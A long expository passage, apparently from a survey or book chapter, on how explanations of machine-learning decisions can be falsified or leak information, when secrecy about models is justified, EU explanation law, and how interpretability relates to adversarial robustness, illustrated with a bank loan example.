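*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalizes this argument. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, just as real applicants here occupy only the line m = p. An owner can keep the model's outputs unchanged on that part while freely choosing its derivatives in the directions that lead away from it. The owner has much more of this freedom with photographs than with loan records, because almost all possible arrangements of pixels don't form a recognizable image.

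One defence keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the real data. In the example, it measures the effect of changing ethnicity and postcode together, which gives −1 for each, whatever k the bank chose. The auditor still can't tell which of the two the bank meant to use, but ethnicity no longer disappears from the explanation. The defence works only if the auditor knows what real data look like, which is harder for photographs than for this town.

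### Explanations from an interested party

All these owners tampered with something, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that an owner may not need to. When an applicant demands an explanation from a bank that refused her, their interests conflict, and the bank chooses how to explain. Post hoc explanations are ambiguous enough that the bank can often find one that suits it. The researchers conclude that such explanations can't achieve the aims of transparency laws.

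The loan formula from the previous section shows how much choice an honest bank has in explaining a decision. The applicant's income had a SHAP share of +0.5 when the bank compared her with people whose average income was 3. If the bank compares her with people whose average is 5, the share becomes −0.5. Both calculations are correct. The bank could also truthfully tell her that she would have passed with a higher income, more years in her job or lower debts. It can choose whichever of these is least likely to provoke a complaint.

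This argument seems right about disputes, but it doesn't apply everywhere. A developer looking for faults in her own model has no reason to deceive herself, although an honest explanation can still miss a fault. A regulator could also remove much of the bank's choice by fixing the method, its settings and the comparison group in advance. But the bank would then know which explainer to design its model around, which is the information Slack and colleagues' attack needs.

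A counterfactual is somewhat different because the applicant can test it. If the bank says an income of 4.6 would have been enough, but refuses her when she reapplies with that income and all other figures unchanged, then either the explanation was false or the bank has changed its model. She still can't tell from a true counterfactual whether the bank left out an easier way to get approved.

### What the defences leave exposed

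Smoother models make it harder for outsiders to manipulate an explanation. Developers can replace the switching units with ones whose slope changes gradually, or penalise large second derivatives during training, though Noppel and Wressnegger note that calculating those derivatives takes a lot of computation. Averaging several explanation methods also helps, since an attack on one often doesn't work on the others. None of these defences stops a model's owner from falsifying an explanation. For example, the formula with the postcode has no curvature, but it still hides the use of ethnicity.

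Stability can even help some attackers. If nearby inputs must always get similar explanations, an attacker who flips the prediction will find it easier to keep the old explanation. Requiring the explanation to change whenever the prediction does helps an attacker who wants to change both. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that a defender may be unable to meet the requirements for resisting every kind of attacker at once.

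An inherently interpretable model, such as Rudin's three rules, has no separate explanation to falsify. But the public must be able to confirm that the published rules are the ones in use, because a fairwashing bank can also publish a short, readable rule list. Even a faithful, readable formula would discriminate if it used postcode in place of ethnicity.

Auditors with access to the model and its code can detect more falsified explanations. They would find Slack and colleagues' detector, or the fair-looking models that a bank keeps for its explanations, and they could compute explanations using methods the bank didn't choose. Even without the code, they could count refusals by ethnic group, since a discriminatory model has to treat real people differently. But they should select the records themselves. Baniecki and Biecek describe a way to sample records so that an unfair model passes a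 fairness test and the sample still looks natural.

The applicant gains least. She gets one explanation, from the bank that refused her, and can't inspect the code or other people's results. An audit may assure her that the bank's model was fair when it was inspected, but she still has to trust that the bank used the same model on her application and didn't choose its explanation to discourage an appeal.

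## When is withholding an explanation justified?

A bank that doesn't explain its decisions can't leak information or lie through explanations. But a rejected applicant then has little chance of spotting a wrong figure in her file, so the bank needs a good reason to withhold an explanation. The usual reason is that an explanation would help people defeat the system.

### The case for secrecy

The security reason for withholding an explanation is most convincing when the people being screened are trying to do harm. Suppose a card issuer blocks any payment above £500 from a phone it hasn't seen before. A thief who learns the rule will spend £490 at a time. A spammer who learns which phrases a filter looks for can reword the message and resend it within seconds. If border officers search travellers who paid cash for a one-way ticket, a smuggler who knows this can avoid the search by buying a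 return ticket by card.

In all three examples, the change is easy to make and makes nobody safer, and one missed case can do serious damage. The secret also doesn't need to last long. If the card issuer replaces its rules every month, it only has to hide each one for a month.

Much of the harm from withholding explanations falls on innocent people. A customer's card may stop working abroad, or officers may search a traveller on every trip, because of a mistaken record that the person could correct if they knew about it.

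### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted protection that depends on a secret design. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army's cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key, which the army can easily change, should need to stay secret. Designs tend to leak eventually, and a secret design gets less scrutiny from people who might report its faults.

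Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it doesn't prove that secrecy is worthless, and it only partly applies to a fraud detector. An attacker can't work out a cipher's random key from its design, but a fraud detector's rules describe what fraud looks like, and a thief can learn something about them from every blocked payment. The closest thing to a key would be a random choice of payments to check. If the card issuer checks a random 1% by hand, a thief who knows this still can't tell which ones. But random checks catch only a small share of fraud, and the issuer would still lose something by publishing its other rules.

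### Defences that hid the gradient

Machine learning researchers have also misplaced their trust in hiding things. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by following a model's gradient, so some researchers tried to make the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, and found that seven relied on obstructing the gradient. Some first processed the image with a step that had no usable derivative. Others altered the image at random, so the gradient changed each time, or ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

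The researchers found a way around each obstacle. If the first step barely changes the image, an attacker can run it normally to get the model's output but ignore it when calculating the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. The attacker can handle random alterations by averaging the gradient over many of them, and long chains of calculations by rewriting the problem in a form whose derivatives are usable.

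These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving the models with 0% to 9% accuracy. They partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy on the much easier task of reading handwritten digits. Training the model on adversarial examples, one of the two defences that didn't obstruct the gradient, kept accuracy at 47% on CIFAR-10 photographs.

This study shows that a gradient can be hard to calculate and still easy to approximate. Athalye and colleagues also point out that when a defence obstructs the gradient, attacks that don't use gradients often work better than attacks that do. The attackers in the study had full access to the models, so it doesn't measure what a bank gains by hiding its whole model from customers.

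### Attackers who make their own explanations

An outsider can also get gradients from a model she trains herself. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues sent images of handwritten digits to a company-hosted network that returned only labels. They trained a substitute on those labels and used its gradients to make adversarial examples. The company's network misclassified 84% of them. The attack transfers because two models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes.

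Attackers can use the same method to produce their own explanations. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, attackers trying to copy a model derived their own explanations of it, which gave them part of the advantage that official explanations would have. In another, attackers built explanations from a surrogate model and used them to reconstruct private images more accurately, even though the service they were attacking offered no explanations.

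Withholding explanations therefore only delays copying, and for how long depends on what else the service returns. In the loan example, the applicant needed only exact scores from a few queries to recover the formula. A bank worried about copying might do better to stop returning exact scores than to stop explaining its decisions.

### When is it worth gaming a system?

Gaming pays when the change costs a person less than a better decision is worth to them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this idea into a game with two moves. First, the decision-maker publishes a classifier f. Then each person decides whether to change their features from x to x′. Approval is worth 1 and refusal is worth −1, so someone whom f would refuse gains 2 by getting approved. They make the change if

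c(x, x′) < 2

where c is the cost of the change, and they choose the cheapest x′ that f approves. The example in the paper is a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success at school. Books are cheap, so parents who learn this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

A decision-maker who knows what gaming costs applicants can allow for it. Suppose each point that a loan applicant adds to her score by gaming costs her 5, and the loan is worth 2 to her. She won't add 0.4 points or more, because that would cost at least 2. If the bank wants to approve only people whose honest scores are above 2.0, it can publish a pass mark of 2.4. An applicant with an honest score of 1.9 would have to add 0.5 points at a cost of 2.5, so she gives up. One with an honest score of 2.1 adds 0.3 points at a cost of 1.5 and gets her loan. The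 bank makes the right decision about both applicants even though its rule is public.

But the second applicant had to game the system to get a loan she deserved. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examines this burden on qualified people, which grows as the decision-maker raises the threshold for approval.

Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient way to find a nearly optimal classifier when the cost function has a simple form, such as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. They proved that for general cost functions, even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable in the worst case. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function they assumed for spammers was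 wrong. Spammers can't freely change everything about their messages, since removing a link to malware, for example, would defeat the message's purpose.

The researchers hoped that public classifiers of this kind could sometimes match the accuracy of secret ones. They wrote that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information leaks out and people can learn from the decisions they see. But they accepted that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well.

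### How secrecy can backfire

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked what happens if a bank raises its pass mark to allow for gaming but keeps the rule secret. Applicants then have to guess the rule from the results of people they know. If f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess, the price of opacity is

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

If a bank's error rate is higher when applicants respond to their guess about its rule than when they respond to the real rule, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

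Small errors in the guess can lead to many wrong decisions. In the loan example, suppose applicants believe the pass mark is 2.39 when it is really 2.4. People with honest scores between 2.0 and 2.39 raise them to exactly 2.39, and those just above 2.39 see no need to raise theirs. The bank refuses all of them, though they all deserve loans. An error of 0.01 has caused wrong decisions across a 0.4 range of scores. If applicants had guessed 2.41 instead, only those with honest scores between 2.0 and 2.01 would have given up, and the rest would have passed.

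Ghalme and colleagues proved that whenever secrecy changes someone's result in this model, it turns an approval into a refusal. Let E be the share of people this happens to, and e the bank's error rate when the rule is public. Some of the lost approvals were mistakes, but secrecy can correct at most e of these and must create at least E − e new errors. The bank's error rate therefore rises by at least E − 2e, and this rise is the price of opacity. If secrecy changes the results of 10% of applicants and the public rule has an error rate of 3%, the increase is at least 4 percentage points.

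They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender, using six features that borrowers could change, such as their available credit. The bank in the simulation used Hardt and colleagues' method. When applicants had seen only a few other cases, secrecy reduced its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Even when each applicant had seen 4,096 cases, accuracy was still about 4 points lower.

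Secrecy also harmed people unequally. When applicants had few cases to learn from, roughly half of the qualified ones lost an approval they would have received under a public rule. Those with few contacts on Prosper's social network had less to learn from. One simulated borrower would have got a loan with her true figures, but she changed them because nearly all of her contacts had been refused, and the lender turned her down.

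Ghalme and colleagues' results count against banks that raise the bar for approval as if everyone knew the rule and then hide it. They don't show that banks in general should publish their rules. Most importantly, the researchers compared public and secret versions of a classifier designed for people who know the rule. A bank that could predict exactly how applicants would guess could design its rule around those guesses, though the researchers consider this less realistic. They also found cases in which secrecy made the classifier more accurate. Finally, they simulated the gaming and took Prosper's own risk scores as the correct answers, rather than whether people repaid.

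### Faking and real improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge each decision by the person's original features, so every change counts as deception in their model. That fits the unread books but not a borrower who pays off her debts and becomes more likely to repay. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019) study a version of the problem in which effort can change the quality being measured as well as the measurement. A decision-maker may then want people to know the rule so that they can see which efforts are worthwhile.

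Applicants can sometimes use the same feature either to fake an improvement or to make a real one. An applicant who borrows from her brother to pay off half the debts on her credit file only looks like a better risk, whereas paying them off from her earnings would make her one. Before a bank hides how debts affect its decisions, it could try to make the measurement harder to fake, perhaps by using the average debt over the past year.

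The law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019) that disclosure enables gaming much less often than companies and governments claim. They ask how closely the measured features are tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can alter those features, and whether the alterations would lead to wrong decisions. A loan applicant can't change her age after learning that it counts against her. If she learns that missed payments count against her and stops missing them, she becomes a better customer. Disclosure causes trouble only when people can easily change a feature without changing what it is supposed to indicate.

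This seems a better test than asking whether a system is used for lending or security. It also seems to justify secrecy, though, about the £500 payment limit and the cash ticket, which are easy to get around and only loosely connected to crime. The test can be applied to each feature separately, so a bank could tell people about their missed payments while hiding its checks for forged payslips.

### Telling people part of the truth

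The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but many want to keep their models secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method for these lenders called Faithful Defense. It works with models made of if-then rules, where the lender refuses any applicant who matches at least one rule.

Suppose one of a lender's rules is to refuse everyone with an income below $5,000. Stating that rule would reveal the decision for every applicant below that income. The lender could instead tell a refused 19-year-old that it refuses people who have an income below $5,000 and are 20 or younger. This is true, but it doesn't reveal how the lender treats older people. For each refusal, the method takes a rule the applicant matched and adds a few other conditions she meets, chosen so that the explanation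 covers as few people in the training data as possible. If an explanation the lender has already given also covers a new applicant, the lender repeats it and reveals nothing new.

The researchers tested Faithful Defense on three credit datasets against attackers who could send 2,000 queries. On two datasets, the attackers' copies usually made more errors than when the lender stated its rules outright, and the attackers sometimes learned hardly more than they would have from decisions alone. The benefit was less clear on the third. Faithful Defense's explanations never described anyone the model would have approved, while LIME's described between 3.3% and 19.8% of approved people, depending on the dataset. After about 1,000 queries, however, one type of attacker sometimes did slightly better against Faithful Defense than against LIME, because she could safely build the true explanations into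 her copy.

The 19-year-old applicant may conclude that she should apply again when she turns 21, but the lender will still refuse her under the real rule. Zhong and colleagues would tell applicants that there may be other reasons for a refusal, but she still wouldn't know that one of the stated conditions made no difference. Although the explanation is faithful in the sense that everyone who fits it gets refused, it can be poor advice. A lender might also have trouble defending a letter that mentions age when age played no part.

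### Blurring the explanation

Other defences alter the explanation itself. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested defences against their membership attack, described earlier. For five explanation methods with no adjustable settings, they applied three changes to the feature scores. Clipping caps extreme scores, which can reveal training records, masking sets very small scores to zero, and the third change adds random noise. For the other ten methods, they searched for settings that leaked less information.

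They measured leakage as the share of training records that the attack identified while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of other records. Their defences reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, and where the explanations got worse, the average loss of utility was 3.3%. For saliency maps of traffic signs, using all three changes cut the attack's success rate from 5.48% to zero. Masking alone also cut it to zero, but made the maps more than twice as sensitive to small changes in the image.

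That 3.3% is limited evidence that the explanations remain useful, because the researchers measured utility only by how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A map that looked the same for every image would get a perfect score but would be uninformative. Some methods also kept leaking training data membership. For example, the attack still identified 14.16% of training records from one type of rule-based explanation on CIFAR-10, down from 45.44%. The study used only images, and the defences have no formal guarantee.

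Differential privacy offers such a guarantee by adding carefully measured noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the model. In Ben Hmida and colleagues' comparison, it reduced the models' utility by between 2.5% and 10%. It also protects only the training records, so an attacker can still copy the model.

Oksuz and colleagues found throughout their review that each defence protected against some attacks but not others. One group slightly altered its explanations to stop attackers from copying a model, which changed the accuracy of the copies by at most 0.65 points. Another defence disguised the model's confidence scores but not its explanations, and a membership attack that used the explanations still reached an AUC of at least 0.872. If a defence adds noise to explanations, attackers may also be able to average it out by requesting the same explanation many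 times.

### Limits on queries and access

A bank can also limit how many explanations each person gets. This slows attacks that need thousands of queries, but an attacker can spread her queries over many accounts. Counterfactual explanations make limits less useful because they let her copy the model with fewer queries, which may look like ordinary use.

It often makes more sense to vary the detail by recipient than to withhold an explanation from everyone. A bank could give a loan applicant the main reasons for her own refusal, a loan officer all the feature scores, and an auditor the model, its code and the records needed to test it. Auditors are fewer than applicants, and the bank can identify them and bind them to confidentiality. Fewer people could then misuse an explanation, and the bank would not be left to judge itself. The most detail would also go to the people best able to detect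 a falsified explanation.

Keeping explanations for auditors creates new secrets to protect. Someone who steals an auditor's copy doesn't need to query the system any further. Stored explanations can also reveal customers' private data, so Oksuz and colleagues recommend that the company encrypt them, restrict and log access to them, and limit how long it keeps them.

### When privacy makes a model easier to fool

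Defences against one attack can make another easier. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied attempts to reconstruct faces from the training data of face-recognition models. They measured leakage by how often a separate model could identify the person in the reconstructed picture.

For three defences that aim to reduce the private information in a model, each percentage point of leakage removed was associated with a drop of 0.31 to 5.4 points in accuracy on adversarial examples, depending on how large a change the attacker could make. The higher figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.3. In one case, a defence cut leakage from 88% to 19% and reduced ordinary accuracy only from 96% to 91%, but it reduced accuracy from 90% to zero when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05% of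 its range.

The researchers attribute this to the patterns the models learn. Some help a model identify a person but are invisible to humans, and tiny changes to the image disrupt them. A model that relies on these patterns is easy to fool, but it gives an attacker little from which to rebuild a recognizable face. To test this, the researchers trained models to use such patterns, and leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%.

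The trade-off did not hold for four other defences, which disrupt the gradients that the attacker follows. It also concerns changes to the model itself, so clipping or blurring an explanation after the model has made its decision does not change the model's robustness. A bank that retrains a model to protect privacy should test the model's robustness again.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses both explanation and security without ranking them. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Suppliers must provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and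 mentions adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

A supplier can often satisfy both articles because Article 13 requires it to inform the deployer, not the public. The Act gives authorities more access than deployers or the public. Under Article 74, authorities can see the supplier's documentation and training data, and in some circumstances its source code.

Under Article 86 of the Act, people affected by a deployer's decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if the decision was based on a high-risk system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself, but doesn't necessarily require access to the model. The right covers most systems listed in Annex III, but not those for critical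 infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can make further exceptions.

The Act treats the three cases for secrecy differently. Annex III lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. A bank may therefore owe an explanation under Article 86 for its credit score but not for its fraud check. Annex III also lists systems that assess the security risk travellers pose. Their suppliers must meet Articles 13 and 15, but register the systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Annex III doesn't list ordinary spam filters.

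Articles 13 and 15 were due to apply to these systems from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15(1)(h)). The AI Act's exception for fraud detection doesn't remove this right. The GDPR's preamble says that access shouldn't harm trade secrets, but that protecting them shouldn't lead a company to refuse all information.

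The Court of Justice of the EU explained how to settle such a conflict in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough.

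If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at risk.

The case was about trade secrets, so it doesn't settle whether a company can withhold an explanation because it fears gaming or fraud. Article 23 of the GDPR allows EU or national legislation to restrict access when necessary and proportionate for purposes such as preventing or detecting crime. A bank can rely on such a law where one exists, but it can't use Article 23 to create its own exception.

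## Are understandable models harder or easier to attack?

If the attacker already has the bank's model, its code and its training data, she can learn nothing new from an explanation, so leakage no longer matters. But a model that people can understand might still be harder or easier to fool than one they can't.

The answer depends on what people understand about a model. They may be able to follow its whole calculation, only find its gradients meaningful, or know what its individual neurons respond to.

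### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses a model's parameters θ to make its average loss small, where the loss L measures how wrong an output is. Adversarial training chooses the parameters that do best when an attacker has altered every training example:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker, who picks the change δ, no larger than ε, that maximizes the loss on x. The outer minimum represents the developer, who trains the model to reduce that loss. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). They move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pull it back if it has gone further than ε from the original, and repeat. Then they train the model on the altered image. With seven steps per image,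 this takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) lists the extra computation as one of the method's main drawbacks.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training has a side effect of making an image classifier's gradients highlight edges and shapes that a person would consider relevant. The gradients of an ordinary classifier look like noise. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), an adversarial example for an ordinary network looks like a noisy copy of the original image, while one that makes a robust network classify an image as a dog tends to contain visible features of a dog.

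Tsipras and colleagues also explained why robustness can reduce accuracy. Suppose one feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time and is too distinct for the attacker to reverse. Hundreds of other features are each slightly informative, and their average is almost always right. An ordinary model uses the average and gets over 99% of cases right. An attacker can reverse the average by shifting each weak feature slightly, so a robust model has to ignore those features and is right only 95% of the time. If the strong feature is right with probability p and a model errs on a share r of ordinary cases, its accuracy under attack is at most r × p/(1 − p). With p at 0.95, a model that errs on 1% of ordinary cases can get at most 19% right under attack.

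In this example, the robust model's gradient points to one strong feature instead of hundreds of weak ones. Making the model robust lowers its accuracy but also makes it easier to interpret.

In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training made networks more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs. Their ordinary network classified 95% of unaltered images correctly, but almost none when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Adversarial training against small changes reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 90.34% and raised accuracy under that attack to 25.37%. Training against changes four times as large lowered the first figure to 76.04% and raised the second to 38.4%.

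### Why robust gradients resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, derived the link for a simple case. Take a model that computes a score Ψ(x) = ⟨x, z⟩, which is the sum of each input times its weight, and picks one of two classes by whether the score is positive. If an attacker adds a change e to the input, the score changes by ⟨e, z⟩. She gets the most from a change of a given length by pointing it along z, where each unit of length moves the score by ‖z‖. To bring the score to zero, she needs a change of length

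ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖

This is the input's distance from the decision boundary. Etmann and colleagues measure how closely an input matches its gradient by the alignment

α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

In this model the gradient ∇Ψ(x) is z, so the two quantities are equal. Both equal the length of x times the cosine of the angle between x and the gradient, ignoring the sign. Among photographs of equal length, the hardest to attack is therefore the one that looks most like its gradient.

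A constant term makes distance from the boundary differ from alignment, as in the bank's loan formula. The refused applicant's weighted sum is 1.7, 0.3 short of the pass mark, and the weights have length 0.71. Her distance from the boundary is 0.3/0.71 = 0.42, but her alignment is 1.7/0.71 = 2.4. The two would be equal only if the pass mark were zero.

Deep networks usually have constants in every layer. Etmann and colleagues proved that in networks built from units that switch on and off, each class score equals the input times the score's gradient, plus a contribution from the constants. The link between robustness and alignment weakens as that contribution grows. It also weakens because the gradient can change before the attacker reaches the decision boundary, and because a map for "dog" doesn't show what separates a dog from the nearest other class.

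One study tested the link between a network's robustness and how closely its saliency maps align with the images. It used 16 networks for handwritten digits and several versions of a larger network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs, all made robust by penalising large gradients rather than by adversarial training. In both groups, median alignment rose with median robustness, although it levelled off for digits. For individual images, the two were closely correlated on digits but not visibly on ImageNet. A clear saliency map for one photograph is therefore poor evidence that the photograph is hard to attack.

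Alignment is also an imperfect measure of how much people can learn from a map. In an image of a digit, the black background has the value zero, so it adds nothing to ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩, even though a missing stroke there may be why the digit is a 3 and not an 8.

### Training for readable gradients

If robust training makes gradients readable, training for readable gradients might make a model robust. Noack and colleagues tested this with a method they call interpretation regularization. They gave the network a target map for each training image and added two terms to the loss, one rewarding a gradient that points in the same direction as the target and one penalising a large gradient. The best targets were gradients from an adversarially trained network, averaged with SmoothGrad and with small values removed.

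The second term makes the result harder to interpret, because small gradients help by themselves. If a model's output changes slowly, a small change to the image does less damage. The researchers therefore trained other networks only to have small gradients, and others to match the same target maps with the pixels shuffled. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training method | Unaltered images | Pixels changed by up to 4/255 | Pixels changed by up to 8/255 |
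|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.00 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Small gradients only | 85.41 | 32.27 | 2.51 |
| Shuffled maps from a robust network | 85.70 | 29.19 | 1.87 |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39 | 28.00 | 1.84 |
| Maps from a robust network | 85.69 | 46.64 | 14.25 |
| Adversarial training | 90.34 | 59.43 | 25.37 |

Under the weaker attack, small gradients explain much of the gain, since even shuffled maps raised accuracy from under 1% to 29%. But small gradients don't explain the further 17 points from intact maps. On handwritten digits, as the researchers shuffled more of the pixels, accuracy under attack fell even though the gradients shrank.

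It's less clear that the extra gain comes from interpretability. On CIFAR-10, maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones, although the researchers had smoothed them in the same way. The useful maps came from a network that was already robust, so they may have helped by indicating which pixels are safe to rely on, whether or not a person could read them.

Noack and colleagues reply that smoothing the robust network's maps made them more readable and usually made the new network more robust. Smoothing raised accuracy from 39.93% to 46.64% under the weaker attack on CIFAR-10. On digits, the new network sometimes did better than the one that had supplied its maps, scoring 41.22% against 32.07% under one strong attack. These results are reasonable evidence that the new network wasn't merely copying the robust one. But the researchers judged readability by eye and didn't test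 whether the maps helped anyone understand the network. They also don't offer the method as a practical defence, because it requires an already robust network.

### Training for stable explanations

In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained networks whose saliency maps stay nearly the same when an attacker alters the image. The values in each map add up to the network's score for one class. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 5 for "monkey" and 1 for "fish". To make the network choose "fish", the attacker must close the gap of 4 by lowering the first score, raising the second, or both. Since each map adds up to its score, the values in the two maps must also change by at least 4 in total. If no small change to the image can alter the maps that much, no small change can make the network choose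 "fish".

During training, the researchers penalised the largest change they could find in the maps. They then ran 200-step attacks on 200 test images. On digits, the better of their two basic methods classified 84.5% correctly at the attack strength used in training, compared with 89% for adversarial training. Under an attack a third stronger, the method classified 38.5% correctly, compared with 0% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, at an attack strength of 8/255, the figures were 29% and 17% respectively.

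Those comparisons favor the new method. Noack and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 38.4% on the same photographs at the same limit, and the robust models that Bunzel collected do even better on average. On a reduced version of ImageNet, one of Boopathy and colleagues' networks got 28% right under an attack about ten times as strong as the one used in training, while an adversarially trained network got 7%. But Boopathy and colleagues' network classified only 66% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 79% for the adversarially trained one.

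The proof requires only that the maps add up to the scores, so it would also hold for maps that nobody could read. When the researchers penalised changes in the correct class's map alone, accuracy on digits was only 12.5% against attacks of the strength used in training, because an attacker could still raise another class's score. The protection seems to come from keeping the scores steady rather than making the network understandable.

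### Simple models can be easy to fool

Anyone can follow the bank's loan formula, yet the applicant got her loan by misstating each figure by only 0.25. However, the formula's simplicity makes the risk easy to calculate. If applicants can misstate every figure by up to ε, a score can rise by at most (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4)ε, so the bank knows that only people who score between 2.0 − 1.2ε and 2.0 can get approved by cheating. With a deep network, developers often have to run the best attacks they know and hope that nobody finds a better one. Athalye and colleagues broke defences that developers had tested this way.

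A single decision tree allows a similar calculation. The bank can measure an applicant's distance from each of the tree's boxes with the opposite decision and take the shortest. That distance can be tiny. If the tree refuses anyone who earns less than £30,000, someone on £29,900 needs only £100 more.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, showed that tree-based models are vulnerable and proposed choosing each threshold by how well it works when an attacker can push nearby inputs across it. If many loan applicants earn about £30,000 and few earn about £34,000, this method may choose a threshold of £34,000, even if £30,000 predicts repayment slightly better. The resulting tree is more robust and just as easy to read.

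Concept bottleneck models are only partly readable. A bird identification model, for example, might first estimate named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, then use only those to identify the species. A person can check the second step, but the first is usually done by a deep network, which an attacker can fool. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that change the predicted concepts but not the final answer. Someone who trusted the model because it reported black wings could be relying on a concept that an attacker had changed. They proposed a form of adversarial training as a defence, so the readable layer didn't remove the need for such training.

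### Neurons that respond to one thing

Researchers call a neuron class-selective if it responds strongly to one class, such as dogs, and weakly to everything else. Such neurons are easy to describe. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the Relationship between Class Selectivity, Dimensionality, and Robustness*, trained networks to have more or less selective neurons. More selective networks were worse at classifying photographs with ordinary damage such as blur or noise, but better at resisting several gradient-based attacks. A developer who encouraged selectivity to make a network easier to inspect might therefore make it somewhat more resistant to such attacks but less accurate on damaged photographs.

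Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others. This usually does little harm because an ordinary input contains few of the features.

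An attacker can make many small overlaps between features add up. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary input activates two of those at full strength, which adds 0.2 to the feature's reading. An attacker who activates all 50 at a tenth of full strength adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, with a change half as large, in straight-line distance, as the one from the ordinary input. If this is how most adversarial examples work, a network with less superposition would be easier to understand and harder to fool, but it could store less.

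Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks easier to attack, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, because networks share dimensions more when features are rare. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. Of the networks they compared, the ordinary one had about twice as much overlap between features as the robust one.

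The researchers couldn't count the features of a real image network directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features at a time. They took a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The autoencoders had lower errors on robust versions of ResNet-18. But robust training might have reduced the error for some other reason, and the researchers couldn't change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

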